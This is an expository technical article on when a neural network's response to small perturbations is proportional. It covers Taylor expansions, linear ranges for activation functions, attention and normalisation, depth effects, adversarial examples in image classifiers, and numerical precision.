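# When a neural network's response to small perturbations is proportional to their size, and what this reveals about its structure

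## What it means for a response to be proportional

A neural network is a mathematical function. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of pixels or a numerical code for text, passes it through a series of layers, and outputs another list. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and applies a simple nonlinear operation to the result. The numbers that pass from one layer to the next are called activations. Training adjusts the weights, and once it stops, the function no longer changes. Anyone with a copy can then run it on an input, run it again on a slightly altered version, and subtract the first output from the second. The difference is the network's response to the alteration. Over some range of sizes, doubling the alteration doubles the response. Researchers use this proportionality to work out the internal structure of networks whose millions or billions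 of weights are very hard to interpret one at a time.

Much of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, its embedding. At each token position, a running vector called the residual stream starts from the embedding and passes through the layers. Each layer adds to it the output of an attention sublayer, which brings in information from other positions, and the output of an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into logits, one score per vocabulary entry, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. The residual stream at each position has 768 components in GPT-2 Small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, and 4,096 in Meta's Llama-3-8B.

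Text can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount, since there is nothing between "cat" and "cot". Researchers therefore perturb either the embedding vectors or the activations at a later layer. In the second case, they run the network up to that layer, add a small vector to the activation, and then run the remaining layers. An input perturbation passes through every nonlinear operation in the network, while one near the top passes through only a few and tests only the part of the network above it. An added vector can also produce an activation that no real text would produce, which makes the result harder to interpret than the effect of slightly darkening a pixel in a photograph.

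### The expansion and the range

Write x for the vector that the experimenter changes, d for the direction of the change, ε for its size (the perturbation strength), and f for everything the network does afterwards. Taylor's theorem gives

f(x + εd) = f(x) + εJd + ½ε²H[d,d] + …

J is the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives: its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes per unit change in component j of x. H[d,d] collects the second derivatives along d, one per output, and measures how fast the slope itself changes as x moves. When d has length 1, the length of Jd is the gain in that direction, the response per unit of perturbation in the limit of small ε. (Many experimenters state ε as a fraction of the activation's length. In that case d has the same length as x.)

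Gain differs between directions, often by a lot. Studying it doesn't require the whole Jacobian, which has nearly 17 million entries for an activation with 4,096 components. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) pick a direction v in the output and compute the row vector vᵀJ for a token's embedding in a single backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients in training. If v has length 1, the largest displacement along v that a perturbation of length ε can cause is, to first order, ε times the length of vᵀJ.

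Dividing the response by ε gives Jd, plus ½εH[d,d], plus smaller terms, and everything after Jd shrinks to zero as ε does. So every differentiable network, even an untrained one with random weights, responds in proportion to a small enough change. (If Jd is zero, the response starts at order ε² or higher.) Saying that a network "responds linearly to small perturbations" is therefore almost uninformative. Researchers learn more by measuring the linear range, the largest ε at which the response is still proportional within a stated tolerance. Calculus allows this range to be one millionth of the activation's length or one half of it, but only the wider range would make derivatives useful for predicting the effect of an intervention of realistic size. Researchers also have to measure whether the range is the same across directions, token positions and layers.

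One example is tanh, an S-shaped function that maps any number into the interval from −1 to 1 and was long a standard nonlinear step in neural networks. At x = 1 its slope is 0.420 and its second derivative is −0.640, so increasing x by a small amount ε changes the output by about 0.420ε − 0.320ε². The second term is 0.76ε times the size of the first, which reaches 10% near ε = 0.13. The exact values are close to this estimate, since tanh(1.13) − tanh(1) is 0.0494, or 9.5% less than the 0.0546 predicted by the linear term alone. Decreasing x by 0.13 instead changes the output by 10.3% more than the linear prediction, because the curve steepens towards the origin. Increasing x by 1 produces less than half the change that the linear term predicts.

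At x = 0, the second derivative vanishes and the linear range widens to about 0.58 for the same 10% tolerance. At x = 3, where the curve is nearly flat, the slope is about 43 times smaller than at x = 1, but the range shrinks only from 0.13 to about 0.10. A small slope therefore does not imply a narrow linear range, though the two are easy to confuse on a nearly flat curve.

### Proportional, additive, linear

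When a response is proportional along a direction d, doubling the perturbation from εd to 2εd doubles the response. The response is additive if its value for εd₁ + εd₂ equals the sum of its values for εd₁ and εd₂. Linearity requires both properties to hold exactly throughout some region, which is a stronger condition than either property holding to a good approximation.

Suppose a network computes a + b + ab, starting from a = b = 0. Changing either variable alone changes the output by exactly the same amount, however large the change. But increasing both by 0.5 raises the output by 1.25 instead of 1. The extra 0.25 comes from the mixed second derivative H[d₁,d₂], which varying a or b alone cannot detect. Such products are common in transformers, since attention computes its weights by multiplying a vector from one position with a vector from another. Two perturbations can therefore each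 have a wide linear range even if their effects don't add.

Kinks cause a different failure, in which responses scale with the size of a perturbation but do not add. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If the input is exactly zero, raising it by ε raises the output by ε, and doubling the increase doubles the response. Lowering the input by ε leaves the output at zero. The two responses sum to ε, but applying both changes together leaves the input at zero and produces no response. A differentiable function cannot fail in this way. If its response is exactly proportional along every direction d, all the way down to ε = 0, then the response must equal εJd, where J is the Jacobian, and this is additive in d.

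Real measurements are only approximate, though, and their errors can add up. Suppose one perturbation raises a logit by 1.0 and another lowers it by 0.9, with each figure correct to within 5%. The first-order estimate of their combined effect is 0.1, with an error of up to 0.095.

Proportionality can also hold along only one direction. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) contains a short proof about stacks of attention layers with no MLPs, biases or residual connections. If the attention weights stay the same when the whole input X is multiplied by a positive number c, then the output is also multiplied by c, so Φ(cX) = cΦ(X). Mathematicians call this property positive homogeneity. Setting c = 1 + ε shows that the response to a perturbation εX is exactly εΦ(X). The identity does not determine whether the response is proportional in any other direction.

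Networks built from ReLU units are exactly linear in patches, called linear regions. As long as no unit crosses its threshold, the network is a linear function plus a constant, H is zero, and the expansion stops after its first term. Most transformers have no such regions because their nonlinear steps are smooth. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short technical note, explains why adding each layer's output to the residual stream does not make them linear either. The stream at a late layer is the sum of everything the earlier sublayers wrote. But adding a vector v at layer q changes the input to every sublayer above q, so the terms of the sum change as well. The late stream is neither the old sum plus v nor, in general, the old sum plus some simple function of v. Most of the nonlinearity comes from the MLPs and the normalisation steps. The note adds that a network without residual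 connections is "linear" in its sublayer outputs in the same trivial sense, with a weight of one on the last sublayer and zero on the rest. Its question, "linear with respect to what?", is useful for checking any claim in this area.

### The exponent depends on the metric

A response usually consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which an experimenter has to reduce to one before plotting a curve. The choice of metric determines whether a perfectly proportional response appears as a straight line or a parabola.

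The length of the difference between the two runs is approximately ε‖Jd‖, which doubles when ε doubles. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Adding εJd to the unperturbed output y turns it through a small angle θ, which is approximately ε times the length of the part of Jd at right angles to y, divided by the length of y. Since 1 − cos θ is approximately ½θ², 1 minus the cosine similarity grows as ε² rather than in proportion to ε. Cosine similarity is also unaffected by changes that only lengthen or shorten the output.

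For language models many researchers compare the next-token probabilities p and q of the two runs with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ). It is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise. Let z be the unperturbed logits, δ the change in them, and A(z) = log Σ exp(zᵢ). Softmax probabilities satisfy log pᵢ = zᵢ − A(z), and substituting this into the definition gives an exact formula:

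KL = A(z + δ) − A(z) − p·δ

The gradient of A is p itself, and its matrix of second derivatives is F = diag(p) − ppᵀ, the Fisher information matrix of the softmax. Expanding A(z + δ) therefore produces A(z) + p·δ + ½δᵀFδ plus third-order terms. The first two cancel, and ½δᵀFδ remains. *JuDi* (2026) works through the divergence with its arguments the other way round and arrives at the same leading term. To first order δ = εJd, with J now running from the perturbed activation to the logits, so

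KL ≈ ½ε² dᵀJᵀFJd

The network's own curvature H does not affect the ε² term of KL. H contributes ½ε²H[d,d] to δ, but this could enter the ε² term only through the part of KL linear in δ, and that part cancelled. As Liu and colleagues point out, the divergence has its minimum of zero when there is no perturbation, so its gradient at that point is zero and any first-order attribution of a change in KL is identically zero.

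| Metric | Leading term for small ε | Effect of doubling ε | Log-log slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in one logit, or in a difference of two | ε × (gradient · d) | ×2 | 1 |
| Length of the difference | ε‖Jd‖ | ×2 | 1 |
| 1 − cosine similarity | ½ε² × (sideways part of Jd ÷ length of y)² | ×4 | 2 |
| KL divergence | ½ε² dᵀJᵀFJd | ×4 | 2 |

A curve of KL against ε therefore starts flat and bends upwards even when the logits change in exact proportion to ε. A flat start is evidence that a network damps small perturbations only if it also appears in a plot of the square root of KL, or of a length such as the norm of the change in the logits.

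The quadratic form δᵀFδ is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the model's own probabilities. Raising every logit equally therefore contributes nothing to it, and changing the logits of tokens with very low probability contributes almost nothing. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) carries the same form back to intermediate layers of GPT-2 Small and finds it highly uneven across directions. Because the prediction concentrates on a few plausible tokens, most of the weight of F lies in a low-dimensional subspace. A perturbation can therefore change the final activation a lot while barely changing the prediction, so gains measured by length and by KL may rank directions quite differently.

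If two directions reach a given response at strengths a and b, and the quadratic form has no cross term between them, their mixtures reach that response along an ellipse with semi-axes a and b. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* compares measured contours with this ellipse. A contour that bulges outside it shows that the network is more sensitive to the two pure directions than to their mixtures, which the leading quadratic term alone cannot produce.

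The quadratic formula is also inaccurate for large changes. Take a vocabulary of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and change the likelier token's logit by δ. The formula gives a divergence of 0.045δ². At δ = 0.1, this is 0.00045, and the exact divergence is 0.00044. At δ = 2 and δ = −2, the formula gives 0.18 both times, but the exact values are 0.11 and 0.29. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) states that neither the true divergence nor its quadratic approximation bounds the other globally. In this example, the logits are exactly linear in the perturbation. The error comes from the softmax and the logarithm, so a KL curve that departs from the quadratic approximation does not by itself show that the layers before the softmax have left their linear range. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) also uses the quadratic form only for small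 displacements, and for larger ones integrates a related distance along a path.

### Testing for proportionality

The quickest check is to plot the response against ε with both axes logarithmic. A power law becomes a straight line whose slope is the exponent, so a proportional response should have slope 1 when measured as length and slope 2 when measured as KL. Departures from proportionality are easy to miss on such plots. For tanh at x = 1, the local slope is still 0.90 at ε = 0.13, where the error of the linear approximation is nearly 10%, and a single line fitted across several decades of ε would hide that error.

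A related method divides the response at each strength by the response at a fixed reference strength and compares the ratio with the expected power of ε. Luick (2024), in *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs*, applies it to weak perturbations of single tokens in language models. The method has the advantage of testing a whole pattern at once. If the responses at fifty token positions all grow by the same factor, the pattern has kept its shape, and the response is scale-invariant, meaning that changing ε only multiplies it by a power of ε. The reference strength must lie inside the range where this scaling holds.

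The most demanding test compares the measured response with the derivative. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez (2026), in *Transformer Field Theory*, add εd to the residual stream of GPT-2-style models at one layer and token, and measure the change r(ε) in a difference between two logits, for example "Madrid" minus "London" after "The capital of Spain is". Their nonlinearity error is

|r(ε) − εr′(0)| / |εr′(0)|

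with the slope r′(0) fitted in a narrow band near zero. For additivity they perturb along two directions separately and then together, and divide the mismatch by the sum of the two separate response sizes. They do not rescale the combined perturbation, so for two perpendicular directions of equal length it is about 41% longer than either one, and the additivity test probes a larger total size than the value of ε suggests. In a further test they replace the fitted slope with the gradient from a backward pass on the unperturbed run, which predicts the response to any direction at that site.

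A fitted slope can differ from a computed gradient. For example, the function x + 0.01 sin(100x) has derivative 2 at zero, but a perturbation of 1 changes its value by only 0.995. Someone who sampled only perturbations larger than 0.1 would find a log-log slope close to 1 and correctly conclude that the response was proportional over that range, but the derivative at zero would overestimate the response by a factor of about two. Networks with many small linear regions could have similar fine wrinkles on a broadly straight function, so an experimenter should say whether a claim of linearity refers to the fitted slope or the gradient.

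Relative error is divided by the size of the response, so rounding noise inflates it as ε approaches zero. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez warn that a large relative error may reflect either real nonlinearity or a site with hardly any signal. As ε shrinks, rounding becomes a problem sooner for metrics that depend on the square of the perturbation. For example, turning a vector by a thousandth of a radian changes its cosine similarity by 5 × 10⁻⁷, only about eight times the 6 × 10⁻⁸ spacing between 32-bit numbers just below 1. A simple way to reduce error from curvature, though not from noise, is to perturb by +ε and −ε and halve the difference between the responses, which cancels the ε² term. For tanh at x = 1 and ε = 0.13, this cuts the error from about 10% to 0.4%.

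The perturbation method also matters. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* mostly rotates the activation towards a direction while keeping its length constant, whereas other researchers add a vector. For small angles, the two methods are equivalent to first order, with the angle in radians as ε. But a rotation follows an arc, so the perturbation itself contains a small ε² term before the network processes it.

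### Two borrowed terms

The term "linear response" comes from physics. *Linear response in neuronal networks* (Cessac, 2019), a review of models of biological neurons, gives two typical examples: Ohm's law, in which electric current is proportional to the gradient of the potential, and Fourier's law, in which heat flow is proportional to the gradient of temperature. For a stimulus that varies in time, the Volterra expansion is the counterpart of the Taylor series, and linear response is its first term. Cessac adds that this term is an essential starting point for real neurons but usually needs nonlinear corrections. Physicists can also use the Green-Kubo relations to compute the constant of proportionality from correlations in the undisturbed system, and *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to averages over neural network weights. For a single run of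 a trained network, proportionality depends only on differentiability, with no equilibrium or average involved.

The term "scale invariance" can mislead because it has several meanings. Luick uses it for a response that keeps its form when the perturbation strength changes. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* uses it to mean that rescaling the whole input doesn't change a classifier's answer. Physicists associate it with power laws and critical points, such as the temperature at which a heated magnet loses its magnetisation. Exactly at that temperature, the magnet's response to a weak field h scales as a power of h less than 1 (⅓ in the simplest theory). The ratio of response to field then grows without limit as h shrinks, so the magnet has no finite gain and no linear range. Springs and resistors have an exponent of 1, and Taylor's theorem implies the same for small changes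 to the input of any smooth function with a nonzero slope. An exponent of 1 in a network is therefore not evidence that the network is at a critical point.

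## What sets the width of the linear range

The width of the linear range depends on the network's nonlinear steps, which in a transformer are the activation functions, the softmax inside attention, and normalisation. Each step is simple enough to analyse by hand, but the whole network's range can still be much wider or narrower than one would predict from the individual steps, because errors in the linear approximation can cancel across units and build up across layers.

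### ReLU: the distance to the next switch

Write z(x) for a ReLU unit's input and b for the threshold at which the unit switches on. Within a linear region, z changes at the constant rate ∇z·d as x moves along d, so the unit switches at

ε = (b − z(x)) / (∇z(x)·d)

A negative value means the threshold lies in the opposite direction. The smallest positive value over all units is the distance to the first switch, and the response is exactly linear up to that point. After the switch, the gradients in the formula must be recomputed, because a switch in an early layer changes the slopes of the units above it.

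Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, turn this into an exact algorithm. It finds where the first layer's units switch along a line, cuts the line at those points, and then repeats the search for the next layer inside each piece. Their toy example is a loan-scoring network with two ReLU units and two inputs, age and income. As an applicant moves in a straight line from age 20 and $30,000 a year to age 30 and $50,000, one unit switches on a third of the way along and the other switches off two thirds of the way along. Three linear formulas therefore describe the output exactly. (The switching points also depend on the weights, so researchers can use them to recover the weights of an unknown network.)

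Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, study the distance from an input x to the nearest switch in any direction, which is the smallest value of |z(x) − b| / ‖∇z(x)‖ over all units. They prove that in randomly initialised networks the average distance is at least a constant divided by the number of units, N. They also measure it in fully connected networks trained on MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits. Averaged over 10,000 sample points, the distance stayed roughly between 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training, or between 0.002 and 0.008 for a network with 192 units. Distances from individual points varied over many orders of magnitude.

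If the same scaling held for a network with a million units, the nearest switch would be about a millionth away, measured straight towards the boundary. A random direction usually meets the boundary at a shallow angle, so with n input dimensions the first switch along it is farther by a factor of order √n, which is 28 for MNIST's 784 pixels. Even with this factor, exact linearity ends after a very short distance in a large network.

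The number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth, since a ReLU network with 3n + 4 units can compute a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth. But Hanin and Rolnick show that adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases removes much of this structure. They also prove that the average number of regions along a line in a randomly initialised network grows only in proportion to the number of units, because a typical unit's input doesn't oscillate enough to cross its threshold many times. Their MNIST networks had about one region per unit along lines through the origin and a training image. The count fell slightly early in training and then recovered.

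Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, extend the argument to n input dimensions. They bound the average number of activation regions (sets of inputs for which the same units are on) per unit volume by (TN)ⁿ/n!, where T is a constant that doesn't depend directly on depth. There are never more linear regions than activation regions, and there can be fewer because neighbouring activation regions can share one linear function, for example if a later layer outputs zero in both. They counted about N²/2 activation regions on two-dimensional slices through input space at the start of training and a similar number afterwards, even in networks that had to memorise random data.

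### Why many switches may change little

The linear range allows a tolerance, so it need not end at the first switch. Take a network with one hidden layer, in which unit i has input weights wᵢ and output weight aᵢ. When it switches, at distance tᵢ along d, the slope of the output changes by cᵢ = aᵢ|wᵢ·d|, whether the unit turns on or off. If g is the initial slope, the response is

r(ε) = gε + Σ cᵢ(ε − tᵢ)

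with the sum running over the units that have already switched. Each correction starts from zero at its own switching point and grows from there.

Suppose g is 1 and a perturbation crosses 400 evenly spaced switches, each of which changes the slope by 0.001. If all the changes have the same sign, the response ends up 20% away from the linear prediction. If the signs are random, the typical error is about 1.2%.

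In a layer with random weights, the slope g is a sum of terms with random signs, one for each of the roughly N/2 active units. After k units have switched on or off, the slope has changed by a fraction of about √(2k/N), so a 10% change takes about N/200 switches, or 50 in a layer of 10,000 units. In that layer, the linear range is dozens of times wider than the linear region around the starting point. Training could widen or narrow the range, depending on whether it gives neighbouring switches the same sign.

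Sotoudeh and Thakur provide some evidence from three networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They study integrated gradients, a method that attributes a prediction to pixels by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image, here a black one, to the real image. Computing the average exactly took between 2,583 and 14,065 gradients per image, depending on the network, because it needs one for each piece of the line on which the network is linear. But between 137 and 269 evenly spaced samples came within 5% of the exact result, leaving out a few outliers that needed more than 1,000. Skipping most of the pieces reduced accuracy only slightly, so nearby pieces must have fairly similar gradients, at least on average. The gradient could still drift steadily along the line, and the whole line would then lie outside the linear range.

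### Smooth activation functions

In a smooth network the slope changes continuously. The second-order term of the Taylor series reaches a fraction τ of the first-order term at

ε ≈ 2τ‖Jd‖ / ‖H[d,d]‖

so the range depends on the ratio of gain to curvature. For tanh with output t, the slope is 1 − t² and the second derivative is −2t(1 − t²). The factor 1 − t² cancels, leaving a range of τ/|t|. At x = 1, |t| is already 0.76, and it can never exceed 1, so the range barely narrows as the curve flattens. (The formula fails near t = 0, where the third-order term takes over.)

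GPT-2's MLPs use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable is smaller than that input. At an input of 0, where GELU curves most, the linear range for a 10% tolerance is about 0.125 in either direction. At an input of 2, where GELU is nearly straight, the range is about 2.0 downwards, and upwards the error never reaches 10%. At GELU's minimum, near −0.75, the range shrinks to zero because the slope is zero, which leaves only the nonlinear response.

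These ranges refer to the unit's own input. Dividing one by |∇z·d| converts it into a perturbation strength at x, as in the formula for ReLU switches. A unit that hardly responds to d therefore places almost no limit on ε. The curvatures of different units can have opposite signs, so they can partly cancel when added, as the slope changes of ReLU units can.

### Attention and saturation

An attention head computes a score for each position it can draw on, and a softmax converts the scores into weights that sum to 1. The head outputs the weighted average of the positions' "value" vectors. If one score rises by a small amount Δ, the corresponding weight p rises by p(1 − p)Δ. This increase is 0.25Δ when p = 0.5 but only 0.0001Δ when p = 0.9999, where the head is saturated, meaning that almost all the weight falls on one position.

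The second derivative is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), so the factor p(1 − p) cancels from the ratio, just as 1 − t² did for tanh. The linear range in the score is 2τ/|1 − 2p|, which tends to 2τ as p approaches 0 or 1. At a 10% tolerance, a saturated head therefore has a linear range of about 0.2 in its scores, even though its gain is 2,500 times smaller than at p = 0.5.

Beyond that range, the derivative can greatly underestimate the effect of lowering the winning score. With p = 0.9999 and a single competitor, the winning score leads by 9.2. Lowering it by 1 reduces p by 1.7 times as much as the derivative predicts. Lowering it by the full 9.2 reduces p to 0.5, a drop more than 500 times larger than predicted. When attention is saturated, the pattern barely responds to small perturbations but changes sharply once a perturbation nearly closes the gap between the scores. This is one reason attribution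 patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation, can miss large effects.

When an attention head saturates, its attention pattern stops responding to small perturbations, but its output still responds to changes in the values. If the attention weights stay fixed, this response is linear: the output changes by the sum of the changes in the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight p. At the position where p is close to 1, a change in the value vector reaches the output almost in full.

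The products inside attention also add curvature. When a perturbation changes both an attention weight and the value vector it multiplies, their product contains a term in ε². When a perturbation changes both the query and key vectors, their dot product, which is the attention score, contains another ε² term before the softmax is applied.

### Normalisation

LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's components, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale γ and shift to each component. RMSNorm, a simpler version common in recent language models, doesn't subtract the mean and divides by the root mean square instead. With γ = 1, and without the tiny constant that prevents division by zero, RMSNorm maps a vector x with D components to √D·x/‖x‖. The output always has length √D and doesn't change when x is multiplied by a positive number.

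To find the Jacobian, add a small vector δ to x and let x̂ stand for x/‖x‖. The numerator gains δ, which contributes δ/‖x‖ to the change in x/‖x‖. But δ also lengthens x by x̂·δ, and dividing by the greater length takes away x̂(x̂·δ)/‖x‖. Multiplying by √D gives

J = (√D/‖x‖)(I − x̂x̂ᵀ)

The matrix in brackets removes the part of δ that is parallel to x, and the factor in front divides the rest by the root mean square of x. LayerNorm also removes any perturbation that raises all components equally. *Transforming Rank* (2026) also considers a variant that treats the divisor as a constant when computing gradients. The variant's output is identical to RMSNorm's, but its Jacobian has no projection, so predictions based on this gradient wrongly show the output changing when x is lengthened.

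The linear range can be calculated from the exact formula. Suppose δ is perpendicular to x, with length ε‖x‖ and direction d̂. The output is √D(x̂ + εd̂)/√(1 + ε²), while the linear prediction is √D(x̂ + εd̂). The ratio of the error's length to the predicted response's length is (√(1 + ε²) − 1)/ε, or about ε/2. This relative error reaches 10% at ε = 0.20. If δ points halfway between d̂ and x̂, it reaches 10% at about ε = 0.14, because δ now lengthens x at first order, which shrinks the rest of the output.

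These limits don't depend on ‖x‖, so the linear range of a normalisation step is a fixed fraction of the residual stream's length ‖x‖. If the stream is ten times longer at one layer than at another, the step's linear range is ten times wider there in absolute terms, and its gain is ten times smaller. The same holds for any smooth function with f(cx) = f(x), because multiplying x by c divides the first derivatives by c and the second derivatives by c², which multiplies the ratio of gain to curvature by c. This is a good reason to state ε as a fraction of the activation's length.

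*Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026), a study of transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly, proves the part about first derivatives and bounds LayerNorm's gain by the largest |γ| divided by the standard deviation of the components. It cautions that the overall size of the stream can be misleading, because each token has its own standard deviation and the token with the smallest one has the largest bound. It also notes that a full transformer block is only approximately scale-invariant, because it contains two normalised sublayers with a residual connection between them. The inverse scaling therefore holds well only where the incoming stream is much larger than what the first sublayer adds.

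Unusually short vectors cause problems in practice. *Forward Pass Domain Adaptation (Without Cross-Layer Backpropagation)* (2026) reports that in OLMo-2, an open language model, the beginning-of-text token has an abnormally small root mean square at certain layers before normalisation. The inverse of this value, a factor in the Jacobian, then becomes very large, and the method has to cap it. By the formula above, such a token has both high gain and a narrow absolute range, which an average over all positions would hide.

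OLMo-2 and Google's Gemma 3 also normalise the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) analyses Peri-LN, a design with normalisation on both sides of each sublayer, and finds that rescaling a sublayer's weights doesn't change its sensitivity, so larger weights do not by themselves mean higher gain in such a model.

### Depth

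The Jacobian of a stack of layers is the product of the layers' Jacobians, so gains multiply. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, work out the consequences for wide, fully connected networks with random weights. If the weights have variance σ²/N in a layer of width N, each layer multiplies the squared length of a small random perturbation, on average, by

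χ = σ² E[φ′(h)²]

where φ′ is the slope of the activation function and h is a unit's input, which is close to normally distributed. If χ is less than 1, nearby inputs converge as they pass through the layers, and the network is in its ordered phase. If χ is greater than 1, they separate, and the network is in its chaotic phase. The rate is often stated as a Lyapunov exponent, λ = ½ log χ, the average growth in the logarithm of the perturbation's length per layer. In *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks* (2026), which mixes two activation functions, λ is negative when tanh dominates and positive when Swish, another smooth relative of ReLU, dominates.

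With χ = 1.21, a perturbation grows by 10% per layer and by a factor of 117 over 50 layers. With χ = 0.81, it shrinks to 0.5% of its initial length over the same depth. In the chaotic phase, a high gain narrows the linear range because the activations settle at a fixed length within a few layers. High gain doesn't necessarily have this effect elsewhere. Two activations of equal length whose correlation is zero or positive can be at most 1.41 times that length apart. A gain of 117 therefore cannot continue past a perturbation of about 1.2% of that length, and each additional layer lowers this ceiling by about 10%. Poole and colleagues also show that the curvature of a simple curve of inputs, such as a circle, grows exponentially with depth in this phase.

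For a rough estimate in both phases, suppose each layer multiplies the perturbation by g = √χ and adds a relative error of κ times the size of the perturbation entering it. If the errors all point the same way, the total relative error is κε(1 + g + g² + …), with one term per layer. Over 50 layers, the sum in brackets is about 10 for g = 0.9, 50 for g = 1 and 1,164 for g = 1.1. In the ordered phase (g < 1), the perturbation reaching later layers is so small that they add almost nothing to the error. The linear range therefore stops shrinking with depth, but the network's response is also tiny.

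*Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) explains why networks that train well tend to start between these extremes. In the ordered phase, the correlation between two inputs approaches 1 over a characteristic depth of −1/log χ, which is about 5 layers for χ = 0.81 and grows without limit as χ approaches 1. Gradients vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic phase. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained successfully when they were not much deeper than the characteristic depth. The theory describes random weights before training, and neither paper derives χ for a trained network.

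In a transformer, residual connections make each layer's Jacobian I + B, where B comes from the layer's sublayers. In the common design that normalises each sublayer's input, B is inversely proportional to the length of the residual stream. If every layer adds an independent vector of fixed length, the stream's squared length grows in proportion to the layer number l, and layer l multiplies the squared length of a perturbation by about 1 + a/l for some constant a. The product over L layers grows as Lᵃ, which is much slower than exponential growth, so a deep transformer doesn't need a finely tuned χ to avoid an extremely narrow linear range.

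Other analyses agree that normalisation restrains growth. *Chaos in reason* (2026) describes it as a "folding" that counteracts the stretching by attention and MLPs. The projection in normalisation removes only one direction out of thousands, so for a typical perturbation nearly all the restraint comes from dividing by the length. *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025) proves that the gain of an attention step followed by RMSNorm stays bounded however large the weight on the attention output. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) gives closed-form expressions for how signals pass through transformers, including the effects of dropout and of correlations between tokens. But a bounded gain puts no lower limit on the linear range, and trained attention patterns are far from random, so the range of a trained language model has to be measured.

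### What training changes

Training can widen or narrow the linear range. The clearest evidence comes from image classifiers and their adversarial examples, which are inputs with small deliberate changes that cause errors. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed these errors to linear behavior, whereas earlier explanations had attributed them to extreme nonlinearity. Even in a linear unit, many small changes can add up to a large one. If the unit has n weights of average magnitude m, and every input component moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output changes by εmn. For MNIST's 784 pixels and ε = 0.25, this is 196m. If each component moved in a random direction instead, the output would typically change by only about 7m, assuming the weights are of similar size.

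The fast gradient sign method, introduced in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", computes the gradient of the loss once and moves each pixel up or down by ε according to the gradient's sign. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate of a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions, to 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, ε = 0.1 produced an error rate of 87.15% in a similar network. The paper also plots the logits against ε for one test image. They are conspicuously piecewise linear, and the wrong answers stay the same over a wide range of ε. The success of a single gradient step is good evidence that the slope keeps its sign over that distance, but the step could succeed even if the slope changed by more than 10% from its initial value.

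Training against such attacks, known as adversarial training, can produce strong nonlinearity if the attacks are weak. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured this with

γ(ε, x) = max |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|

where ℓ is the loss and the maximum runs over all perturbations δ that change no pixel by more than ε. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, networks trained against attacks of one or two gradient steps had γ of order 10, while those trained against four or more steps had γ of order 0.1. The weakly trained networks had learned a loss surface so convoluted that a short gradient search failed to find the adversarial examples that still existed.

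Qin and colleagues then added γ and a penalty on the change that the gradient predicts to the training objective. Together the two terms bound how much any allowed perturbation can change the loss. On CIFAR-10, the network trained this way classified 52.81% of images correctly under their strongest attack, against 49.79% for ordinary adversarial training with the same architecture and activation function. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, their method reached 47% for ε = 4/255 and trained five times faster than adversarial training.

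A month later, Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the linear explanation directly. The line from an image to its adversarial version crossed many linear pieces, and in normally trained networks it usually crossed more than a line in a random direction did. Many pieces with similar slopes would still be compatible with Goodfellow's argument, so they also compared the gradient at the image with the gradients along the way and found a mean difference of more than 250%. This is strong evidence against a nearly constant gradient, but weaker evidence about the response along the line, which depends only on the gradient's component in that direction. The attack can work as long as that component increases the loss on average.

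They also found that adversarially trained networks had up to five times fewer linear pieces for the same change in input. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports a similar pattern on 10,000 ImageNet images. It picks two random perturbations, compares the loss at a point on the line between them with the corresponding weighted average of the losses at the two ends, and squares the difference. This squared error was about 100 times smaller in robustly trained models than in a normally trained one, so the difference itself was roughly ten times smaller.

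This error and γ are both absolute errors in the loss, so neither directly measures the linear range. A model can have a low value of either because it has less curvature relative to its gain or because it responds less to all perturbations, and robust training encourages both effects. Separating them requires dividing the error by the size of the first-order response, as Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez do for language models.

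### Rounding

Curvature sets the largest perturbation for which the response stays roughly proportional, and the precision of the number format limits how small a perturbation an experimenter can study. Many large language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. Neighbouring values differ by about 0.8% (2⁻⁷) just above 1 and by 0.4% to 0.8% elsewhere.

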